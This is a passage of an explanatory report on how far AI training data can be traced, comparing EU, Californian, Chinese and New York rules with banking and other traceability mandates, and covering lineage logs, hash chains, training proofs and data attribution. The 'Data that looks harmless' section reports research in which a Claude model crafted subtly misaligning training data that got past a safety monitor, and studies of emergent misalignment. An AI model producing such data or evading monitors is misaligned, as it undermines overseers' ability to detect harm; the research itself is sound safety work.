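Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, more than Citigroup paid in its two rounds of fines over data and risk controls.

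The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

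Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and if the company still does not reply, the Commission can fine it just for not replying.

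No fine over a training-data summary appears to have been published, but only four months have passed. The Commission has an advantage over the ECB because it can fine a provider directly for breaching Article 53. An empty field for crawled domains would also be far easier to prove in court than an insufficiently integrated data architecture.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that companies have released or substantially changed since 2022 and that Californians can use. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets on its website, covering twelve topics. Among them are:

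- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number of data points, which the developer may give as a general range;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- how the developer cleaned or modified it, and for what purpose;
- when the developer collected it and first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

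Many of the required disclosures call for only a yes or no. For example, a developer can answer the copyright question by stating that its datasets include copyrighted works, which doesn't tell a copyright holder whether a particular book is among them. The law names no agency to check the summaries and sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

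The early disclosures are correspondingly thin. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's as a list of broad categories: public internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. Orr considers such documents performative. That may be a fair judgement of their value, but developers who are asked for a high-level summary will usually provide one, so the vagueness is partly the legislature's choice.

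xAI has challenged the law in court. It argues that the required disclosures would take its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compel it to speak in violation of the First. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Banks have had less reason to raise this objection, because they show their lineage to a supervisor who keeps it confidential. A rule that makes developers publish their sources informs competitors and opposing lawyers at the same time as the public, and Orr notes that copyright lawsuits have encouraged developers to be less open.

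Orr's deeper criticism, which would apply even to a very detailed summary, is that developers build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps, which conceals the choices they made. Research on crawlers suggests, for instance, that the order in which they visit pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. A list of domains would not explain that. Banks' hand-drawn lineage maps have a similar weakness. But the reasons for a choice are harder to check than the name of a dataset, and requiring developers to give reasons might only lead them to word their summaries more carefully.

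#### Were developers more open before these laws?

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford researchers, scores large AI developers on 100 indicators of openness about their models. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, particularly how they acquired it and what it contained.

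Part of the fall may come from changes in the test, because the researchers revised the indicators for 2025 and added new ones on how companies acquire data. The two averages, like banks' ratings from different years, therefore do not measure quite the same thing. The Index shows that large developers disclosed little about their data just before California's law took effect, but the 2025 edition came out a few weeks too early to show whether the law helped.

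### China asks for proof of the source

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. They must explain during an inspection the source, size and type of the training data and their rules for labelling it.

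A technical document from early 2024 made this more concrete, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025. The 2024 document requires providers to keep records that make each data source traceable: the licence for an open dataset, a valid contract for bought data, and a record of the collection for data they collected themselves. They must also check each source before using it, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules.

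This goes further than the American or European summaries in one respect, because an inspector can ask for the contract behind a dataset. In the terms used for banks, asking for the contract is a demand for provenance. A licence shows that a developer had permission to use an archive, but not what the developer did with each document afterwards.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, supervises the rules with other agencies. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The standard is officially only recommended, but a provider that departs from it has to satisfy the same officials some other way. Sanctions range from warnings and correction orders to suspension of the service. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not their assessments, so outsiders cannot check how many providers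 keep proper records of their sources. The threat of refusal probably works better than a small fine, since a provider must register before it earns any money.

### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers the results of AI tools, not their data, but it has the longest public compliance record of the rules described here. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city have had to get an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

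The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law does not require employers to act on a low ratio, and the audit does not cover where the tool's training data came from.

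*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find these documents. In the study, 155 students searched the websites and job postings of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only where the tool's output outweighs every other criterion, overrules a human decision or is the sole basis for one. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can reasonably consider itself exempt, and it does not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell a violation from an exemption. They suggest that the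 same discretion may explain why nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two. One reason may be that candidates rarely know that a tool has rejected them. Another is that operators at the city's helpline misdirected complaints, sending three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

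The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, which they could not confirm because they could not determine whether each tool fell under the law. The gap between one and 17 still shows, as on-site inspections of banks did, how much a compliance rate depends on who does the checking.

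The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts as a separate violation, so an employer that broke the law for a year could owe more than half a million dollars. But an employer could safely expect to pay nothing, because there were only two complaints on file and one violation found.

### How do the AI rules compare with BCBS 239?

BCBS 239, as the ECB applies it, requires a bank to show every step that produced a figure, field by field. Nearly all the AI rules instead require developers to describe their datasets. A developer could comply fully with Article 53 or AB 2013 and still be unable to tell whether a particular document was used to train the model.

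No AI rule in the table requires an equivalent of attribute-level lineage for training data. Article 12 of the AI Act comes closest to following one item, since its logs cover single events, though those events happen after training. China's standard requires separate proof for each source, but a source may contain millions of documents.

The AI rules also leave more of the checking to the companies or the public than the banking rules do. A bank's supervisor can test the bank by requesting data at short notice and timing the response. The AI Office has the legal powers to do something similar, but California's law does not assign such testing to any agency, and New York's agency mostly waited for complaints.

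| Rule | What it traces | Depth | Scope | Deadline | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCBS 239, as the ECB applies it | Risk figures, back to the point where data enters the bank | Each field and every step | Key risk indicators and their critical data elements | January 2016 for the first G-SIBs | Bank supervisors, including by inspection and fire drill | Letters, binding orders, capital add-ons, periodic penalties |
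| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 | Data used to train and test a system | Description of datasets, their origin and preparation | High-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly the provider; national authorities afterwards | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events while a system runs | Single events | High-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly the provider; national authorities afterwards | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
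| AI Act, Annex XI file | Data used to train and test a model | Type, provenance, amount and filtering | General-purpose models, except most open-source ones | August 2025; older models August 2027 | AI Office, on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, public summary | Sources of training data | Main datasets and domains; size in broad ranges | All general-purpose models | August 2025; older models August 2027 | AI Office and the public | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
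| California AB 2013 | Training datasets | High-level summary on twelve topics | Generative AI available to Californians | January 2026 | No named agency | None of its own |
| China's measures and standard | Sources of training data | Licence, contract or collection record for each source | Generative AI services for the public | August 2023; standard November 2025 | Internet regulator and other agencies | Warnings, orders, suspension of service |
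| New York City Local Law 144 | A hiring tool's results | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Tools that largely decide hiring or promotion | July 2023 | Auditor hired by the employer; city agency | $500 to $1,500 per violation |

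## How far can AI developers trace what went into a model?

A developer that logs its training data from the start can tell the local newspaper whether it trained a given model on a given article, but no log can show whether the article affected a particular answer. The laws described above don't require such a log, and for many published models nobody outside the developer can even name the datasets.

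Tracing a model's data can therefore mean answering any of four questions, each harder than the one before:

1. Which sources did the developer use?
2. Did it have permission to use them?
3. Which exact records, such as single web pages or conversations, reached which version of the model?
4. Which of those records caused the model to behave in a certain way?

A developer can show where its training data came from with a list of suppliers and websites. It also needs contracts and licences to show that it had permission to use the data, and these may be missing or wrong. It needs lineage for every page to tell which records went into which version of a model. Finding out which data caused a model's behaviour requires experiments on the model.

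### One article's route through a model

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about a bridge closure, and a developer's crawler downloads it. The developer also licenses a news agency's archive, which contains the same text. One program strips menus and advertisements from the page, and a filter scores it for quality. Another program looks for duplicates and finds the newspaper's copy, the agency's copy and two more on websites that republished the article without permission. It happens to keep one of the unauthorised copies and deletes the other three.

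The developer then chooses a mixture, meaning how much of each kind of text to use and how often to repeat it. In this case, the mixture includes the article twice. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

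The article may reappear in other forms. A second model turns it into questions and answers, which become synthetic data. Human raters compare two answers about the bridge, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer the raters prefer. The developer may include the synthetic questions in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Next comes distillation, in which the developer trains a smaller, cheaper model on the large model's answers. After release, a chatbot built on the small model fetches the newspaper's current page, which an editor has since corrected, and queries a traffic service for road closures.

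The table shows what the developer can record at each stage. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Stage | Cheap to log | Easily lost | Impossible to recover later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Address, time and hash of each page | The site's terms and opt-outs on that day | The page as it was, if nobody kept a copy |
| Licensed data | Contract, delivery date, file hashes | The supplier's own sources | Cleaning steps the supplier never recorded |
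| Filtering | Filter version and score for each page | Pages the filter rejected | Decisions of a filter that nobody saved |
| Removing duplicates | Addresses of all copies, kept and deleted | Addresses of the deleted copies | Which sources the surviving copy stands for |
| Mixing | Share and number of repeats of each dataset | Late changes to the shares | The actual selection, if nobody saved it |
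| Pretraining | Order of batches, code, settings, checkpoints | Restarts and skipped batches | The same weights, by running the training again |
| Synthetic data | Generating model's version, prompt, date | The source text behind each example | How a withdrawn model would have answered |
| Human feedback | Instructions, ratings, coded rater identity | Disagreements between raters | A rater's unstated reasons |
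| Fine-tuning | Starting checkpoint and dataset version | The starting model's own data | Data that its developer deleted |
| Distillation | Teacher model's version, prompts and answers | The teacher's training data | The link to a teacher that nobody named |
| Retrieval and tool use | Documents and replies used for each answer | Version of the search index | A live page or reply as it was that day |

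When a developer removes duplicates from its training data, it may keep another site's copy of a newspaper article and delete the newspaper's own, along with its address. If the newspaper later asks the developer to take out its work, a search for the newspaper's domain won't find the remaining copy. Saving the addresses of deleted copies would have taken very little space. Without them, the developer would have to find the original pages again, and some may no longer exist.

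Sources can also change without the developer noticing. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a crawling service that changes how it removes duplicates. This changes the training data, and the developer can see the change later only if its software recorded the state of the source at the time. Even changing how often a program retries a failed download can alter a dataset.

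A bank that has lost its data lineage can often reconstruct it by reading old code. A developer can do the same for its filters if it kept the code and the data, but it can't reconstruct the training this way. Two runs with the same data and code produce different weights, because the chips perform operations in varying order and small rounding differences grow over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how a model was made. This limit matters less to a developer that saved its data than to an outsider, who cannot rerun the training and compare the results.

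Researchers have also tried to infer from a finished model's output whether a certain record was in its training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that such tests can't reliably confirm this or rule it out, particularly for large models.

Retrieved documents are easier to trace than training data because they are part of the model's input. The chatbot's operator can log them and test whether one affected the answer by removing it and asking the same question again. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend tagging every answer with the versions of the model, prompt template, search index and safety filters that produced it. They report that the usual software for running models does not yet do this.

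### Can a developer keep a record of every page?

Keeping such a record appears to take little computing power. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a log designed to reveal later tampering. Writing one event took about 22 microseconds on a single processor core in a run of 10,000 events, and about 39 in a run of 100,000. If a developer logged five steps for each of 10 billion web pages, writing the 50 billion events at those speeds would occupy one core for 13 to 23 days, and a developer has thousands of cores. At 500 bytes per event, the log would fill 25 terabytes.

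Nakrani did not test anything near that scale. The larger expense is probably engineering, because every program that splits, merges or rewrites text has to pass on the identifiers of the pages it started from. Building this into a new pipeline is much easier than adding it to an old one.

Fully open models come closest to complete documentation. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data and code of its Olmo models along with the weights. The French company Pleias, whose public summaries received some of the best grades, released Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain and permissively licensed text. Complete documentation of such a model would consist of a fixed version of the data, the code that filtered it, the data mixture, the order of the training data, the checkpoints, and a licence for each source.

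Outsiders can do things with this material that they couldn't do with a summary. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset, by how strongly each would push a model towards unsafe answers. The scoring took about an hour on eight high-end chips. They removed the worst-scoring 20% and trained several models on the rest. One type of automated attack on the models' safety training then succeeded up to 22% less often, while the models' general abilities stayed largely the same or improved.

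A developer that trains on licensed archives and users' conversations cannot publish everything this way. It could keep the same records privately and show them to an authority, as banks do with their lineage records.

### Do licences survive reuse?

Much of the evidence on lost provenance comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. An early audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), traced the sources and licences of 1,858 datasets widely used for fine-tuning. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), the audit found that many of the datasets lacked clear licence documentation and that a permissive label did not always match the terms of the underlying source.

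Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from datasets to models and then to the applications that use them. They started with 152,246 models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of such a model. They could link only 39,942 of these, or 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets named by any of a model's ancestors. An outsider cannot identify the training data for the other 74%.

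They then examined chains in which the dataset, model and application were all labelled with permissive licences. These licences allow reuse if people pass on the licence text and copyright notice.

| Item | Has both licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|
| Datasets | 2.3% |
| Models | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 74.2% |

Even when a dataset had both, only 28% of the models trained on it kept its notice. When a model had both, 6% of the applications that used it kept its notice.

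These figures make the legal problem look somewhat worse than it is. Someone who labels a dataset "MIT", a well-known permissive licence, probably means to let others use it, even without attaching the licence text. The audit also provides little information about the largest developers' internal records. But the same licences apply on GitHub, and most projects there comply. Programmers have long put a licence file in a standard place, and their tools look for it. The low figures for models therefore seem to result from habits and tools more than from any technical obstacle.

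Some licence labels are hard to classify. In *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), researchers built a similar set of 264,431 chains and dropped 12% of them because at least one licence label fitted none of their seven categories. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reported that over half of Hugging Face repositories had incomplete documentation and that work on a machine-readable standard for data provenance was unfinished. Without such a standard, software cannot easily check whether a label is consistent with the labels upstream.

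### Models made from other models

Most models in Hugging Face's long family trees started from another developer's weights. A developer may fine-tune an existing model, add an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour), or merge several models by averaging their weights. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) used automatic rules to check 908,449 models in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* and found that 55% had a possible licence problem, or missing or conflicting information. Adapters built on another model lacked a licence in 57% of cases. Licence terms changed between parent and child models in 8% of fine-tuning links. The rules flag possible problems and do not make legal findings.

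Suppose a small company merges two models. One is an open model that a university fine-tuned on three datasets. The other is a model that a start-up distilled from a commercial one. To list every record behind the merged model, the company needs the university's fine-tuning data, the open model's original training data, the start-up's prompts and answers, and the commercial developer's training data. It probably has none of these, and the commercial developer has good reasons to refuse to share its data.

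Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing standards for signed software records cannot represent how AI models derive from one another. Those standards assume that each file has one parent and that anyone can repeat the step that produced it. A distilled model inherits from both its teacher and the dataset of prompts, and a merged model inherits from every model that went into it. A compressed copy may also keep the original model's name although it behaves slightly differently, so a name alone does not identify a version.

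Distillation is the hardest link between models to detect from outside, because the student model contains none of the teacher's weights. Han and colleagues describe detecting such hidden links as an open research question. Researchers have had some success using models' weights or characteristic answers to infer which models are related. But identifying the teacher doesn't reveal what data it was trained on.

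In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Its report recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could automatically list the models to withdraw. This lack of forward traceability made a complete recall impossible.

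### Signed logs and proofs of training

An outsider who receives a developer's log has to decide whether to believe it. Cryptography can solve only part of this problem.

The simplest method is a chain of hashes. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits, deletes, inserts or reorders an entry, the hashes no longer match. Nakrani made 2,000 random alterations of these kinds, and the check detected all of them. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. Someone who controls the whole log could still alter it and recalculate every hash. To make such changes detectable, the developer can regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, which keeps it for comparison.

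A hash chain protects an entry only after somebody has written it. If the developer leaves out a pirated archive or records a false licence, the chain preserves the false account. Digital signatures identify who vouched for a record, but an attacker who has taken over the training computers can obtain valid signatures for a corrupted model.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the steps before training separately from the training run itself. Many of the earlier steps, such as cleaning text, produce the same output each time, so an auditor with access can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training run then depends on weaker evidence, such as confirmation from special hardware of which software is running on it. They note that such hardware checks do not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. For the newspaper, though, the repeatable steps matter most, because they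 determine whether its article reached the training data.

A zero-knowledge proof could cover training too. It lets someone demonstrate that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. The system that Akgül and colleagues built works roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to its dataset, including the sources, licences and preparation steps. It cannot change the dataset afterwards without breaking the commitment.
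2. For each training step, a program produces a proof that the developer selected examples from that dataset and updated the weights by the stated rules.
3. The program combines these proofs into one, which anyone can check.

The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to check. But producing it takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step on texts of 2,048 tokens, so a run of 10,000 steps would take 47 to 87 hours to prove if the program handled one step at a time. The method also made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising a standard measure of its uncertainty by 2% to 3%.

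These proving times are for fine-tuning that updates only small adapters, and the proof starts from a public base model without covering that model's training data. If each step covered a single text of 2,048 tokens, proving a pretraining run on 10 trillion tokens at the faster speed would take one prover about 2,600 years. The real figure would be much higher because pretraining updates every weight. Proofs of fine-tuning may soon be practical for sensitive uses, but a regulator cannot expect one for the pretraining of a leading model. A proof also would not show that the licences listed in the commitment are genuine.

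### Which records caused an answer?

Even a perfect log would not show whether the bridge article taught the model to answer, correctly, that the bridge closed in March. The log would record that the article was in two batches, but the model could also have learned the date from an agency report, a council notice or the synthetic questions. Every batch adjusts the same weights, so no part of the model comes from one article alone. To establish that the article caused the answer, the developer would need to know what the model would have answered without it, which the log does not record.

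The direct way to test an article's influence on a model is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Repeating this for each of billions of records would be too expensive, and the results can still mislead. If two articles contain the same fact, removing only one may change nothing, even though removing both would leave the model unable to state the fact.

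Data attribution methods try to estimate the effect without retraining. The best-known kind, influence functions, scores a training record z for an answer q as

influence(z, q) ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the model's error on the record, which describes how training on that record would shift each weight, and g(q) is the gradient of its error on the answer. H describes how sharply the model's error changes when the weights move in different directions. A high score means learning the record also made the answer more likely. For example, if the model had only two weights and we left out H, gradients of (2, 1) for the answer and (3, 0) for the record would give a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. A record with a gradient of (−1, 1) would score −1, meaning it made the answer slightly less likely.

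A real model has billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate H and compress the gradients. The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest possible error, which it rarely does.

#### How well does attribution work?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of scoring how much each training record influenced a model, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find that supported a certain fact or grammatical pattern, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on the full data had learned the fact or pattern, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences. They checked how many of the ten records with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

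For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the records that the influence methods ranked highly matched the pattern. For facts, the best result was 35% with Common Corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. Most of the highly ranked records for a fact were still related to it. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they might mention Paris but not France. For one grammatical pattern, an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time and beat all three influence methods.

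The experiment also showed that a developer that deletes the obvious sources of a fact cannot assume that a model trained on the remaining data won't know it. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its data reasonably supported. The second model, trained without the supporting sentences, failed to learn 261 of these but still learned the rest. The filter may have missed some supporting sentences, and the model may have guessed some answers from general patterns.

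The problem persists in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Developers struggle to trace what a model learned back to specific documents, partly because training data repeats itself. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. TRAK, a leading tracing method, found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

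Yu and colleagues also corrected two flaws in standard methods. These methods average scores over a whole document, although the evidence may lie in a few words, and they give little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. The corrections raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one setting, a method went from finding 1% of them to finding them all. Attribution may therefore improve quickly, but these results come from fine-tuning on invented facts that each have a clear source, unlike most of what a model learns in pretraining.

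Checking an attribution result by retraining takes a lot of computing, even for small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 hours of graphics chip time to check theirs, although their training data was no more than about 100 million tokens. Such checks are necessary because attribution scores can be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed data or changed its weight.

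*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim about the data. In a copyright dispute, a developer could choose a method that gives the newspaper a low score, and the newspaper's expert could choose one that gives it a high score. For now, attribution can help decide which records to examine first, but it is too unreliable to settle who deserves payment or blame.

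### Data that looks harmless

Developers screen training data for dangerous or offensive content, but data can pass this check and still damage a model. Researchers first noticed a related effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on insecure code began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested at Anthropic whether a Claude model could produce such data on purpose. The examples had to make a small research model misaligned but still get past a monitor much like the company's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, but the result still shows that an approved dataset is not necessarily safe.

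Predicting the damage by reading the data is also difficult. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would noticeably increase a certain kind of misbehaviour. When simply asked, leading models gave a harmful case a higher probability than a harmless one 48% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A system that combined an AI's reading of the dataset with three other measures, such as how common each kind of misbehaviour was, reached 80%. But removing the examples it flagged in a real dataset did little to improve the resulting models' behaviour in open-ended conversations.

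Developers can learn more once a model has gone wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of training examples with those of the harmful answers the model later gave. Given a random example of insecure code and a random example of secure code, their method scored the insecure one higher 87% of the time for a model from the developer Mistral, but only 60% of the time for one from Qwen. The Mistral result is good enough to help an investigator considerably, but the Qwen result is not much better than guessing.

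Developers can use a perfect lineage record to identify who supplied a dataset, but not to tell whether it is harmful, so lineage would not have stopped the data in any of these experiments. If developers cannot establish that data is safe from its content alone, an unknown supplier is a reason to check it more closely.

Lineage is most valuable after someone discovers a problem. Suppose a developer has twelve versions of a model, and three of them give strange advice. If its records show that only those three were trained on one contractor's examples, it has a strong lead without an attribution method. It can retrain one version without the examples to test the suspicion, then find every smaller model it distilled from the three. A developer without those records would have to search all its data for examples that had already passed its screening.

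## Have other traceability laws done better?

Five other traceability mandates suggest that banks are fairly typical at keeping records, so their delay may be a reasonable guide to other industries. Two of the mandates were working within about six months of their deadlines, at least for the companies that mattered most, and two ran years late. Under the fifth, companies report on time, but most of those that investigate in depth cannot say where their materials came from.

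| Mandate | What it requires | Original deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Entity Identifier | One code per company | January 2018, for trading in the EU | Full effect from July 2018 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Yearly audit of controls over the accounts | Financial years ending from June 2004, for larger companies | Began five months late; Congress exempted small companies in 2010 |
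| Drug Supply Chain Security Act | Electronic record of each package of medicine | November 2023 | Larger firms due in stages during 2025; small pharmacies exempt until November 2027 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Record of every step of every securities order | November 2017 to November 2019 | Order database complete in December 2021, whole system in July 2024 |
| Conflict minerals rule | Report on the origin of four minerals | June 2014 | Reports arrived, but many companies still don't know the origin |

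### One code for each company

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators faced the same problem as the mismatched customer IDs in the shipping example, but across the whole financial system. No common code showed which of Lehman's many companies owed money to whom. In 2012 the G20 governments endorsed the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company or other legal body. Anyone can look up a code in a free public database. To get one, a company fills in a form and pays a fee, usually no more than about $100 a year, and the issuer checks the details against an official register.

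The code spread fastest where companies could not trade without it. From 3 January 2018, EU rules barred investment firms from trading for a client that was eligible for an LEI but had none. The number of codes worldwide roughly doubled during 2017, to about a million. But two weeks before the deadline, the EU's markets regulator found that some clients still had no code. It let firms trade for these clients for six months after the deadline, provided the firm first applied for a code on the client's behalf.

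In 2019 the Financial Stability Board found that the codes had almost complete coverage in the derivatives and securities markets of many countries. But it estimated that only 2% to 7% of eligible organisations in its member countries had one. Many companies also fail to renew their entry each year, so the code may be right while the address or parent company listed with it is out of date.

### Audits of financial controls

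Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Under section 404, the managers of a listed company must assess each year whether its internal controls keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Auditors often use a walkthrough, following one transaction, such as a sale, from the first entry to the published accounts. This tests a sample of the routes that data takes, so the company doesn't need a permanent map of every data field.

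Larger companies started complying with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about five months later than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had first planned. In the first year, auditors judged the controls ineffective at about one in six of these companies, and within a few years the share fell to well under one in ten. Companies that got a bad result had still complied, because the law requires only that the audit be done. A bank has to pass to comply fully with BCBS 239, so comparing the two rules on speed alone makes section 404 look better than it should.

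The cost was far above the forecast. In 2003 the SEC estimated an average of $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fee. The 217 companies surveyed by an association of finance executives spent an average of about $4.4 million in the first year, fees included. Those companies were larger than average, which explains part of the gap. In 2007 regulators let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks, and an SEC survey later found that the average cost had fallen from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million.

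The SEC postponed the auditor's part for small companies several times, until Congress exempted them permanently. Whether a company needs the audit still depends on its regulatory category. In 2026 the SEC proposed reducing these categories to two, big and small, according to PolicyRisk's rule digest *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail*. This could change which companies need the audit, depending on where the SEC draws the line.

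Companies probably complied with Section 404 quickly because auditors already examined them every year, and because a listed company that doesn't file a complete annual report can lose its listing.

### Medicines, package by package

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 is meant to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines out of American pharmacies. Each package carries a barcode with a product number, serial number, lot number and expiry date, as Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers* explains. Whenever a package changes owner, the seller must send the buyer an electronic record of the transaction.

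Congress allowed ten years for this, until November 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed enforcement after hearing from pharmacy organisations. The FDA gave everyone an extra year, then exempted firms in stages. Under its *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond Stabilization Period*, eligible manufacturers had until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025.

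The FDA first gave small pharmacies until November 2026 to comply. In August 2026 the trade publication Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reported another extension, to 27 November 2027, while the FDA finishes assessing their situation. According to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, the exemption covers pharmacies whose owner employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians, and their suppliers where the exemption affects them. Firms don't have to tell the FDA that they are using the exemption, so the agency cannot simply count how many pharmacies are behind. Other firms that cannot comply may ask for a waiver, and the FDA has received "numerous" requests.

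Every manufacturer, wholesaler and pharmacy has to exchange matching data with its partners, which is harder than printing serial numbers. If a wholesaler ships 48 bottles but its data file lists only 47 serial numbers, the pharmacy has to set the extra bottle aside until the wholesaler finds the error, even though the medicine is probably genuine. Pharmaceutical Commerce notes that smaller pharmacies have fewer resources to build or adopt data-exchange systems.

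In principle the law penalizes missing records severely, because a pharmacy may not accept a medicine without the required record. But if the FDA had enforced this rule in November 2023, patients could have gone without genuine medicines because of faulty data files. Companies could see that this made the rule very hard to enforce.

### Every order on the stock market

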